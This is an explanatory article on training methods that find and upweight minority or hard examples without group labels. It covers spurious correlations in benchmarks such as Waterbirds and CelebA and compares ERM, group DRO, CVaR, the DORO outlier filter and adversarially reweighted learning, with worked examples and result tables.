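# Methods for finding hard and minority training examples without group labels

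## Minority examples and why ordinary training gets them wrong

A classifier is a model that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers usually judge it by its average accuracy, the share of test examples it gets right. A high average can hide very low accuracy on a small part of the data, so researchers have developed training methods that give such parts more weight. The most direct methods need group labels, annotations that mark which part of the data each training example belongs to. These labels are expensive to collect, and most datasets lack them. Other methods therefore try to find the neglected examples from a model's behaviour during training and give them more weight.

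The usual test case is Waterbirds, an image dataset in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background.

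| Group | Training images | Share | Rule "water means waterbird, land means landbird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | right |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | right |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | wrong |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | wrong |

The rule in the last column does not depend on the bird. It is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images (95.0%) and wrong on the other 240.

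The link between background and bird is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the task. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car classifier, where the body of the car is a robust cue and a highway behind it is a spurious one. A group is the set of examples that share a class and a spurious attribute, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. Majority examples are those where the correlation holds, while minority examples come from under-represented groups, usually ones where it fails. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate, and it is zero for a model that classifies birds by background alone.

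### What ordinary training minimizes

Training adjusts a model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's output fits the label of an example. With the common cross-entropy loss this number is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. A confident correct answer (*p* = 0.99) costs about 0.01 and a confident mistake (*p* = 0.05) about 3. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the model θ with the lowest average loss over all *n* training examples:

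$$J_{\text{ERM}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ell_i(\theta)=\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,L_g(\theta)$$

Here *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* is the loss on example *i*, and *L<sub>g</sub>* is the average loss within group *g*, which has *n<sub>g</sub>* members. The right-hand side is the same quantity sorted by group, and it shows that each group's average loss is weighted in proportion to the group's size. In Waterbirds, a change in the average loss for landbirds on land affects the objective 62 times as much as the same change for waterbirds on land.

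A model can therefore rely on the background even when the training procedure works as intended. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that regression models face a trade-off between test loss and reliance on the spurious feature, so using the feature can improve predictions as long as the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. An ordinary test set will not expose the problem in that case.

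The obvious remedy is upweighting, which means multiplying an example's loss or sampling it more often so that it counts more. If the groups are known, a common choice is to weight each example by the inverse of its group's share. A waterbird on land then gets a weight of about 86 (4,795/56) and a landbird on land gets about 1.4, so the four groups contribute equally.

Equal contributions need not produce equal accuracy, because some groups are easier to fit than others. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues adapted to large neural networks, instead minimizes the loss of the worst labelled group, which is the largest of the averages *L<sub>g</sub>*:

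$$J_{\text{group DRO}}(\theta)=\max_{g}\,L_g(\theta)$$

The algorithm keeps one weight per group. At each step it raises the weights of groups with high loss, rescales all weights so that they sum to one, and updates the model in proportion to the weight of the current example's group. The weights therefore change as the model does. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, some fixed set of weights would lead to an equally good solution. This equivalence can fail for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks. In a counterexample with two data points, group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting ends at 1.0.

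Group DRO needs the group label of every training example, though not of test examples. The methods in the following sections do without these labels, so *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) treats group DRO as an "oracle", an upper bound on what one might expect from such methods. A method without these labels could still score higher on some dataset, because a low worst-group loss in training does not guarantee the best worst-group accuracy on new data. The comparison is still useful because the gap between ERM and group DRO roughly measures how much the labels help, and a method can be judged by how much of that gap it closes.

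### The other benchmarks

Three more datasets appear in most of the experiments. CelebA consists of celebrity portraits, and the task is to say whether the person has blond hair. Gender is the spurious attribute, since 24% of the women in the training set are blond but only 2% of the men. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 images. A group that goes against the correlation is not always a minority, however. Liu and colleagues count non-blond women as one such group, although it is the largest in the dataset, with 71,629 images.

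In MultiNLI, a model is given two sentences and must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions more often have a negation word such as "never" or "nobody" in the second sentence, an artefact of how crowdworkers wrote the sentences. By the counts in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), 76% of pairs with a negation word are contradictions, against 30% of the rest. But only about 7% of all pairs contain such a word, so a model gains far less from this shortcut than from the background in Waterbirds. The smallest group, entailments with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 examples.

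CivilComments contains online comments, which the model must classify as toxic or not. Comments that mention a demographic identity, such as a religion or a gender, are toxic more often than others. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with realistic shifts between training and test data, has 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels. These groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities. Group DRO was not designed for overlapping groups, so researchers often train it on four coarser groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any identity. The smallest of these contains 12,731 toxic comments that mention no identity. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a smaller training set of 148,304 comments, with 1,003 in the smallest group.

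Yang and colleagues also distinguish spurious correlation from attribute imbalance, where some attribute values are much rarer than others, and from class imbalance, where some labels are much rarer than others. They classify Waterbirds as having all three, CelebA as having spurious correlation and class imbalance, and neither MultiNLI nor CivilComments as having spurious correlation. A method that succeeds on all four benchmarks may therefore do so partly by correcting simple imbalance.

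### Memorization and the limits of upweighting

Large networks have enough parameters to fit every training example, including the rare ones. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained standard image and language networks with ERM until they stopped improving. Worst-group accuracy on the training data was at least 99.9% for Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. On the test data it was 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7% respectively, although average test accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA was about 95% or higher.

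Replacing ERM with group DRO under the same settings raised the Waterbirds figure to 76.9%, but left the CelebA figure at 41.1% and raised the MultiNLI figure by less than a point. The effect was weak because when every training loss is zero, any weighted sum of the losses is also zero, and so is the loss of the worst group. The same perfectly fitting models therefore minimize the ERM, upweighting and group DRO objectives, whether or not they use the bird to classify the image.

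How a network can be right about all 56 waterbirds on land and still fail on the next one is the subject of Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. A network can fit an individual image through incidental details, say the exact arrangement of some branches, that affect its output on that image and hardly any other. This is what "memorizing" means here. Their hypothesis is that, among all the models that fit the training data perfectly, training tends towards those that memorize the fewest examples. A network that follows the background has 240 images left to memorize. Suppose that a network which reads the bird itself misjudges 10% of the images, because of blur or an odd pose. It has about 480 left, and the background is the cheaper solution. (The 10% is an invented figure for illustration.)

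They make the argument precise for a linear classifier. Each input has one core feature that reflects the label, one spurious feature, and many pure noise features that let the classifier memorize single examples. Without regularization, logistic regression converges to the max-margin classifier, which separates the classes by the widest gap, with or without group weights. This classifier corresponds to the smallest weight vector that fits all the data. The squared norm of a solution based on the spurious feature needs to grow only with the number of minority examples, while that of any solution based on the core feature grows with the size of the whole training set. If the majority is large enough and the spurious feature clean enough, the classifier therefore relies on the spurious feature, and its error on the worst group is at least 2/3. Without the noise features, the reweighted classifier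 has a worst-group error below 1/4.

The proof assumes that the majority makes up at least 99.95% of the data, far more than the 95% in Waterbirds, so it shows that the mechanism can operate but gives little indication of how large the effect is in practice. In one series of experiments on real images, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained models of different sizes, each with inverse-frequency group weights. On CelebA, the narrowest network did not fit its training data perfectly and had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while wide networks with zero training error had worst-group test errors above 60%.

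One remedy is to discard majority examples until all groups are the same size. This can leave little data (224 images in Waterbirds), but a large network trained on such a subset of CelebA had a worst-group test error of only 15.1%. The result fits the hypothesis, since removing majority examples reduces the number that a network relying on core features would have to memorize, while reweighting doesn't change it. However, this subsampling requires group labels.

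The other remedy is to keep the network from fitting every training example. An ℓ<sub>2</sub> penalty does this by adding the squared size of the parameters to the loss, and early stopping does it by ending training before the fit is perfect. In their 2019 group DRO experiments, Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on Waterbirds from its default of 0.0001 to 1.0. Group DRO then reached a worst-group accuracy of 97.5% in training and 84.6% on test data. ERM under the same penalty fell to 35.7% and 21.3%, worse than without it, so regularization alone does not solve the problem. It prevents the model from fitting some examples, and the weights on the examples in the loss determine which ones. Idrissi and colleagues found that group reweighting also depended on limiting the fit in a small synthetic problem, where it worked at first but worst-group accuracy declined as training went on. Choosing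 when to stop usually requires group labels on a validation set, and even methods that don't use group labels in training rarely avoid this requirement.

### Three causes of a high loss

The same experiments suggest how to find minority examples without group labels. After a single pass over Waterbirds, the ERM model classified 7.1% of its worst group correctly, or 4 of the 56 waterbirds on land. The other 52 stood out by their high loss. Networks often learn the spurious pattern first, so high loss early in training is a natural clue that an example belongs to a minority group. By the end of training, the network has memorized these images too, so their loss no longer distinguishes them.

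A hard example has a high loss for any reason, and being in a minority group is only one reason. Waterbirds on land have a high loss because they are rare. A clear photograph of a gull in a forest is easy to classify from the bird itself, and giving it extra weight in training can push the model towards doing so. Label rarity matters as well as group rarity. Liu and colleagues found that waterbirds on water, a majority group, were 2.4 times as common among an early model's mistakes as in the training data. They suspect this is because only 23% of the images show waterbirds.

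Other examples are intrinsically difficult because the input does not determine the label. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports that about ten annotators rated each comment, and their votes produced a score between 0 and 1. Researchers then convert the score to a yes-or-no label, and *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) uses a cutoff of 0.5. With that cutoff, a comment that six of ten annotators found toxic and one that four of ten found toxic get opposite labels, though the annotators were equally divided over both. A good model should be unsure about such comments, so its loss on them stays high even though there is little to learn from upweighting them.

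Wrong labels are the most damaging cause of high loss. If a landbird on land is mislabeled as a waterbird, a model that relies on the background confidently predicts "landbird", and the loss is as high as for a real waterbird in a forest. If 2% of the 3,498 landbirds on land were mislabeled this way, there would be about 70 such images, more than the 56 real waterbirds on land. Upweighting high-loss examples would then train the model more on errors than on the group it was supposed to help. Real data can mix the causes further because, as Sagawa and colleagues note in the 2020 paper, one group may contain more label noise than another.

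Group labels would separate these cases, but someone must already know which attribute is spurious and check it on every example. Without these labels, a training method has to look for a substitute in the inputs, their class labels and whatever it can measure on a model during training.

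## Upweighting the highest-loss examples at every step

The most direct measure is each training example's loss under the current model. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimizes the average loss under the worst reweighting of the data, within a set limit on how uneven the weights can be. In group DRO, all members of a labelled group have the same weight. Without group labels, the limit applies to the weights of individual examples, and at every step the weight goes to the examples with the highest current loss.

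### Why a neglected group can shrink

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, applied DRO to unknown groups because of a problem with services that retrain on their own users' data. If a speech recognizer makes many errors on one accent, some of the people who speak with it stop using the service. They then contribute less data, the next model serves the accent worse, and more of them leave. In symbols, the expected number of users *λ<sub>g</sub>* from group *g* changes from one round *t* to the next as follows:

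$$\lambda_g^{(t+1)}=\lambda_g^{(t)}\,\nu(L_g)+b_g$$

Here *ν*(*L<sub>g</sub>*) is the share of users who stay, which falls as the group's average loss rises, and *b<sub>g</sub>* is the number of new users.

Under ERM, even two groups that start at equal size can become increasingly unequal. Suppose that half the users want the answer −1 and half want +1, and that the model must give everyone the same answer, with squared distance as the loss. ERM returns the mean, 0, which gives both halves the same loss. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the mean moves towards that group's answer and the other group's loss rises, so more of that other group's members leave. Hashimoto and colleagues show that any small imbalance grows if the share of users who stay is *e*<sup>−loss</sup>.

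They also simulated a classification task with two groups of 1,000 users each. One boundary classifies both groups well, but the best boundary for either group alone classifies only half of the other correctly. Under ERM, the group that fell behind lost accuracy rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs, while DRO kept its accuracy at 0.8.

To test DRO with people, Hashimoto and colleagues trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, with the African-American share ranging from 10% to 90%. Crowdworkers retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects using one of the systems, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used 1,000 responses to simulate how the two user groups would change over time. DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from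 0.70 to 0.85, with slightly worse results for the other group. This is weaker evidence than a field trial, since the workers typed assigned tweets and nobody actually left the service.

### From a limit on the weights to the worst fraction

Hashimoto and colleagues limit the reweighting by its chi-squared divergence, which measures the average squared difference between the new weights and the old ones. The worst case under this limit has an equivalent form with a threshold *η*:

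$$J_{\chi^2}(\theta)=\min_{\eta}\left\{C\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(\ell_i-\eta,\,0)^2}+\eta\right\}$$

The constant *C* depends on the assumed size of the smallest group. Examples with a loss below *η* have no influence on the model, and above *η* an example's influence grows with how far its loss exceeds *η*.

A simpler limit is a cap on each weight, which leads to the conditional value at risk (CVaR). *Contextures* (2025) notes that CVaR is widely used in finance, where a model needs to perform well when the market is at its lowest. For a chosen fraction *α* of the *n* training examples, the objective is

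$$J_{\text{CVaR}}(\theta)=\max_{q}\sum_i q_i\,\ell_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n},\quad \sum_i q_i=1$$

Suppose that one example has some weight while another with a higher loss is still below the cap. Moving a little weight from the first to the second raises the sum, so the original weights weren't the worst case. The worst case therefore fills the examples to the cap in order of decreasing loss. When *αn* examples have reached 1/(*αn*), the weights add up to one and every other example gets zero. The objective is thus the mean loss of the worst *α* fraction. (If *αn* is not a whole number, the last example gets what remains.)

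Take ten examples with these invented losses and *α* = 0.2, so that the cap is 1/(0.2 × 10) = 0.5:

| Loss | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight under ERM | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weight under CVaR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

ERM minimizes the mean of all ten losses, 0.77, while CVaR minimizes the mean of the two highest, (2.0 + 3.0)/2 = 2.5. The next CVaR update uses only those two examples. If it brings both losses below 0.9, the example with loss 0.9 enters the selected set at the following step.

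In practice, a program computes the loss on each example in a small batch and updates the model on those with the highest losses. *PERO* (2026), which applies CVaR to the classification of encrypted network traffic, estimates a loss threshold during training and averages the gradients of the batch examples above it. Its convention for *α* is reversed, so 0.9 means the worst 10%. A small *α* makes this selection very noisy. Liu and colleagues used batches of 128 images on CelebA and settled on *α* = 0.00852, or about one image per batch.

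Focal loss is a softer version of the same idea. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) introduced it for training object detectors under a large class imbalance. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy loss −log *p* by (1 − *p*)<sup>*γ*</sup>, where *p* is again the probability of the correct class. With *γ* = 2, an example with *p* = 0.99 keeps 0.01% of its loss, one with *p* = 0.5 keeps 25%, and one with *p* = 0.05 keeps 90%. The factor shrinks gradually as *p* rises and depends only on the example's own probability, so the method needs no ranking or threshold. It lacks the guarantee that CVaR gives for groups.

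### What the worst fraction guarantees

If a group makes up a share *p<sub>g</sub>* of the *n* training examples, and that share is at least *α*, giving each member the weight 1/(*p<sub>g</sub>n*) and every other example zero produces the group's average loss *L<sub>g</sub>*. These weights are within the cap of 1/(*αn*) because *p<sub>g</sub>* ≥ *α*. CVaR is the maximum weighted loss over all permitted weights, so it is at least *L<sub>g</sub>*. This bound holds for every group of that size, including groups nobody has identified. In the ten-example case, no pair can have a mean loss above 2.5. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) also prove in *DORO* that the chi-squared objective is never below CVaR when both assume the same minimum group size, so CVaR gives the tighter bound.

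This kind of bound can still be too loose to help. If the minority group consists of the examples with losses 0.5 and 0.9, its mean loss is 0.7, well below 2.5, and it receives no weight. Training can then lower the objective for a long time without improving the group. Hashimoto and colleagues expect the bound to be tight when the members of each group have similar losses, and loose when a group with a low average has a few members with very high losses. They also advise against using the method for decisions on loans or university admissions, because the examples it protects may not belong to the demographic groups that have suffered discrimination.

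The guarantee applies to loss and implies very little about accuracy. Suppose the loss is 1 for every mistake and 0 for every correct answer, and the model is wrong on a share *e* of the data. If *e* is below *α*, the worst fraction contains all the mistakes and CVaR equals *e*/*α*. Otherwise CVaR equals 1. In both cases it depends only on the overall error rate, regardless of which group the mistakes fall on. CVaR can therefore favour a minority only if its members have larger losses than other misclassified examples, since more frequent errors are not enough. Like group DRO, CVaR has no effect on a network that already fits every training example perfectly.

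### Which examples the objective selects

Liu and colleagues checked how well the selected examples match the minority. As they trained models with CVaR, they periodically used the group labels to count how many of the *α* fraction of training examples with the highest loss belonged to the group on which ERM does worst. For each dataset, they used the *α* that gave the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

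On Waterbirds, with *α* = 0.2, the share of waterbirds on land in the selected set oscillated between 1% and 10%, compared with 1.2% in the full training data, and at some points the set contained only 20% of the group. The 10% figure must be approximate or refer to a smaller selection, because a fifth of the training set is 959 images, and the group's 56 images can make up at most 5.8% of that. One would expect this oscillation from a procedure that drops examples as soon as their loss falls.

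The CelebA result is more informative because *α* equals the exact share of blond men, the smallest group. A perfect selection would consist of exactly these 1,387 images. CVaR selected about 180 of them (13%), and the other 87% of the selected images came from other groups. Knowing the size of the minority was not enough to find it. On MultiNLI, with *α* = 0.5, the worst group's share of the selected set fell steadily during training.

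The worst-group accuracies on test data reflect this poor selection:

| Dataset | *α* | ERM | CVaR | Group DRO | Share of the gap closed by CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.2 | 72.6% | 75.9% | 91.4% | 18% |
| CelebA | 0.00852 | 47.2% | 64.4% | 88.9% | 41% |
| MultiNLI | 0.5 | 67.9% | 68.0% | 77.7% | 1% |
| CivilComments | 0.5 | 57.4% | 60.5% | 69.9% | 25% |

The only large gain, on CelebA, came with a drop in average accuracy from 95.6% to 82.5%. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff on CivilComments. CVaR reached a worst-group accuracy of 23.0%, against about 2% for ERM, but lost between five and six points of average accuracy. A variant of group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. These accuracies are far below those of Liu and colleagues, so methods should be compared only within each study. In both studies, CVaR closes less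 than half of the gap between ERM and a method that uses group labels.

Three of the four values of *α* in the table are also much larger than the smallest group's share of the data, so the guarantee from the previous section does not apply to them. Only a weaker bound holds. Because losses cannot be negative, a group's average loss is at most *α*/*p<sub>g</sub>* times the CVaR, and on Waterbirds that factor is 17. Zhai and colleagues likewise found that the best *α* on CelebA was far above the smallest group's true share, which contradicts the choice of Liu and colleagues on the same dataset, though the two teams used different networks and different sets of groups. Either way, a developer can't set *α* to the size of the group that needs protection and expect the best result.

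### Outliers and the DORO filter

Mislabeled examples also have high losses, so CVaR gives them the largest weight it can. Hashimoto and colleagues raised this objection themselves, noting that classical robust statistics protects an estimate by rejecting the most extreme data points, whereas DRO concentrates on them. They left open whether one algorithm could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers.

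Zhai and colleagues tested DRO on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. On the original 5,049 training examples, both CVaR and chi-squared DRO were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated during training even as their losses fell steadily. The researchers then trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining data, DRO became accurate and stable. This alone doesn't prove that outliers were the cause, because the procedure removes a fifth of the data without distinguishing errors from valid but unusual cases. A second test gave more convincing evidence. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ERM became only slightly worse, while both DRO methods became much worse and unstable again.

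Their remedy, DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization), assumes that a fraction *ε* of the training data consists of outliers. At each step it drops the highest *ε* fraction of losses in the batch and applies DRO to the rest. With *ε* = 0.1 in the ten-example case, it drops the example with loss 3.0. The worst 20% of the remaining nine is 1.8 examples, so the loss of 2.0 gets a weight of 0.56, the loss of 0.9 gets 0.44, and the objective falls from 2.5 to about 1.5. An example dropped at one step can return later if its rank changes.

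On CelebA, the filter raised CVaR's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 72.2%, compared with 53.9% for ERM. On CivilComments, it raised CVaR's worst-group accuracy from 63.9% to 68.0%, compared with 64.6% for ERM, though the confidence intervals for the two CVaR results overlap. Zhai and colleagues used 16 overlapping groups on each dataset. The gains for chi-squared DRO were smaller, at 0.6 points on CelebA and 1.6 on CivilComments. The filter also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of CVaR's worst-group accuracy across epochs fell from 21.5 to 16.8 points, still about twice the figure for ERM.

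### When the filter removes the minority

DORO leaves out the examples with the highest loss, which is where one expects to find the minority early in training. The best value of *ε*, the fraction left out, was 0.005 on CelebA, or 814 images in the whole training set. If the blond men had the highest losses, that would be enough to remove 59% of them, and *ε* = 0.01 would be enough to remove them all. On Waterbirds, leaving out 1% could remove 48 of the 56 waterbirds on land.

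Accuracy on CelebA is consistent with this danger. As Zhai and colleagues raised *ε* from zero, worst-group accuracy first rose and then fell. They suspect that the value at the peak, 0.005, is the true share of outliers in the dataset. But the curve would look the same if the filter removed mostly errors at first and then more and more minority examples. Distinguishing between these explanations would require counting the discarded images by group.

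Zhai and colleagues prove that no method can always avoid the problem. One of their proofs compares two models on data in which a fraction *ε* of the examples is unusual. To illustrate with invented losses, let *ε* = 0.01 and *α* = 0.05, and suppose model A has a loss of 10 on the unusual 1% and zero elsewhere, while model B has a loss of 1 everywhere. If the unusual examples are genuine, A has a CVaR of 10 × 0.01/0.05 = 2 and B is better, with a CVaR of 1. If they are errors, A is better because its CVaR on the clean data is zero. The training data are identical in both cases, so no method can identify the better model from those data alone.

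They also prove a positive result, which bounds the worst-group loss on clean data by the larger of two terms:

$$\max_g L_g\le\max\left\{3\,J_{\text{DORO}},\;\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}\right\}$$

*J*<sub>DORO</sub> is the filtered CVaR on the training data, *α* is the share of the smallest group, and *σ*<sup>2</sup> is an assumed upper limit on the average squared loss. With the CelebA values *α* = 0.0085 and *ε* = 0.005, the second term is about 25*σ*. The assumption about *σ* already limits the average loss of any group of that size to *σ*/√*α*, or about 11*σ*, so the theorem adds nothing at these values. By the same comparison, the theorem can be informative only if *ε* is below roughly *α*/9. The guarantee is therefore limited to datasets in which outliers are much rarer than the minority, where a filter is least likely to remove the minority by mistake.

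The published gains also depend on group labels for choosing models. Zhai and colleagues chose each run's stopping point by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data. When they used average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of DORO with CVaR on CelebA fell from 72.2% to 45.4%, slightly below ERM's 45.8% under the same rule. Choosing the model with the lowest CVaR on validation data gave only 39.8%. When Liu and colleagues tuned plain CVaR by average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 75.9% to 62.0% on Waterbirds and from 64.4% to 36.1% on CelebA.

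*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) analyses a similar objective for models that predict the time until an event. It proves that the exact solution first assigns the available weight to the examples with the lowest losses, then concentrates on the highest losses among them. This rule depends only on the losses and the limits on the weights, so it still cannot distinguish a rare valid example from a mislabeled one with the same loss.

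In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) argue that CVaR and related objectives are a poor starting point for robustness to outliers because they amplify extreme data points. They instead use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far data points have to move to turn one dataset into another. Their algorithm has a proven error bound even if an adversary has replaced a fraction of the training data. The proof covers generalized linear models with convex losses, not deep networks, and robustness to small movements of the data is a different goal from good performance on a rare group.

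*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) weights groups of examples rather than single examples. It adapts pretrained models for tabular data by dividing the training examples into estimated groups, keeping that division fixed, and running group DRO on it. A single wrong label has little effect on the average loss of a large group, so it can't raise the group's weight much by itself. The method protects a real minority only to the extent that the estimated groups separate it from the rest of the data.

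## Letting an adversary choose the examples

The methods of the previous section mostly set an example's weight from its loss alone, so a rare valid example and a mislabeled one with the same loss get the same weight. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) restricts the weights further by having a second model, the adversary, compute each one from the example's features and class label. This method, adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), trains the adversary to choose weights that make the weighted loss high, and trains the main model, the learner, to make predictions that keep it low. If the adversary is simple enough, it can raise the weight of one example only by raising the weights of similar examples too.

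Lahoti and colleagues developed ARL for settings such as US consumer lending, where lenders must treat demographic groups fairly but generally may not ask for an applicant's race or sex. Other features can still carry information about the group. For example, postcode often correlates with race.

### Regions of error

ARL relies on computational identifiability, which is defined relative to a family *F* of functions that each map an example's features *x* and label *y* to 0 or 1. A group is computationally identifiable if some function in *F* returns 1 for every member and 0 for every other example. A large enough family can single out almost any set of examples, including the mislabeled ones, while linear rules can only separate examples on opposite sides of a flat boundary.

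Lahoti and colleagues illustrate the idea with two groups of points in a plane, described by their horizontal and vertical positions. A boundary fitted to either group alone separates that group's classes well, but a single boundary fitted by ERM to all the points makes more mistakes on one group. These mistakes cluster among the positive examples at the bottom of the plot, so a rule based on vertical position and label can find them without using group membership. Random label errors would be scattered across the plot, and no simple rule would isolate them.

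A linear rule can also miss groups that matter. Suppose a linear adversary's only inputs are the background and the label in Waterbirds. It gives each example a score of *c*, plus *a* if the background is land and *b* if the label is "waterbird". The two minority groups score *a* + *b* + *c* (waterbirds on land) and *c* (landbirds on water), and the two majority groups score *a* + *c* and *b* + *c*. Both pairs add up to *a* + *b* + 2*c*, so the minority groups can't both score higher than the majority groups. If waterbirds on land get the highest score, landbirds on water get the lowest.

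### The objective and the weights

The adversary is a network with parameters *φ* that gives each example a score *f<sub>φ</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*, *y<sub>i</sub>*) between 0 and 1. ARL converts the scores to weights *λ<sub>i</sub>* and trains the learner *θ* to minimize the highest weighted loss that the adversary can produce:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\,\ell_i(\theta),\qquad \lambda_i=1+n\cdot\frac{f_\phi(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_{j} f_\phi(x_j,y_j)}$$

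With four examples and scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the scores sum to 1.2. The first example gets a weight of 1 + 4 × 0.9/1.2 = 4, and each of the others gets 1 + 4 × 0.1/1.2 ≈ 1.33. If all four scores were equal, every weight would be 2 and ARL would reduce to ERM with a doubled loss.

The rescaling prevents the adversary from raising the loss simply by increasing all the weights, because they always sum to 2*n*. The added 1 keeps every example in the training. Writing *q<sub>i</sub>* for an example's share of the total score shows how the two parts combine:

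$$\sum_{i}\lambda_i\,\ell_i=n\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i+\sum_i q_i\,\ell_i\right)$$

The first term in the brackets is the ERM objective, and the second is an adversary-weighted average. ARL thus distributes half of the total weight evenly and the other half according to the scores, whereas CVaR can give most examples no weight.

CVaR also caps the weight of each example, but the ARL formula does not. If every score but one were zero, a single example would receive just over half of the total weight. Only the adversary's simplicity protects against this. Lahoti and colleagues used a learner with two hidden layers and found that a linear adversary worked best on their small datasets. They warn that a more flexible adversary can find smaller regions of error but may fit outliers.

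Training alternates between a step that updates the learner to reduce the weighted loss and a step that updates the adversary to increase it. Each model stays fixed while the other is updated.

### Results on three fairness datasets

Lahoti and colleagues tested ARL on three datasets of personal records. Adult has 40,701 records from a US census survey and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. LSAC has 27,479 records of law students and is used to predict who passes the bar exam. The version of COMPAS they used covers 7,215 defendants. They removed race and sex from the inputs and used them only afterwards, to measure performance by group.

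They measured AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Always predicting the more common class can give a model high accuracy, but not a high AUC.

They compared ARL with ERM and with two versions of the chi-squared DRO of Hashimoto and colleagues. One version set the loss threshold *η* by Hashimoto and colleagues' own procedure, and the other set it for the best overall AUC. ERM and DRO got extra hidden units to compensate for ARL's second network. The results are averages over ten runs with different initial parameters:

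| Dataset | Method | Overall AUC | Worst group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | ERM | 0.898 | 0.867 | 0.875 |
| | DRO | 0.874 | 0.843 | 0.891 |
| | DRO, tuned for overall AUC | 0.899 | 0.869 | 0.933 |
| | ARL | 0.907 | 0.881 | 0.942 |
| LSAC | ERM | 0.813 | 0.790 | 0.824 |
| | DRO | 0.662 | 0.638 | 0.677 |
| | DRO, tuned for overall AUC | 0.709 | 0.683 | 0.729 |
| | ARL | 0.823 | 0.798 | 0.832 |
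| COMPAS | ERM | 0.748 | 0.674 | 0.774 |
| | DRO | 0.619 | 0.572 | 0.593 |
| | DRO, tuned for overall AUC | 0.699 | 0.616 | 0.704 |
| | ARL | 0.743 | 0.658 | 0.785 |

ARL's largest gain over ERM is for Black women in Adult, the smallest group, whose AUC rose from 0.875 to 0.942. The second version of DRO reached 0.933 for the same group, and the difference of 0.009 is smaller than ARL's standard deviation across runs (0.013). On LSAC, the gains over ERM are about 0.01 or less.

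On COMPAS, ARL raised AUC for the smallest group but lowered it for the worst group, from 0.674 to 0.658. Lahoti and colleagues describe this as no notable difference, although the drop is twice the size of the worst-group gain on LSAC, which they count as an improvement. They suspect noisy labels in COMPAS are partly responsible.

Part of ARL's lead over DRO may come from the range of settings in the search. Chi-squared DRO behaves almost like ERM when the threshold *η* is far below every loss, so a version tuned for overall AUC should come close to ERM if the search includes such thresholds. Yet it fell short of ERM by 0.104 on LSAC and 0.049 on COMPAS.

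Lahoti and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size without group labels, using overall AUC in cross-validation (training on part of the training data and testing on the rest, in rotation). This makes the gains on Adult more impressive than those of CVaR and DORO on CelebA, which largely disappeared when researchers tuned those methods by average accuracy.

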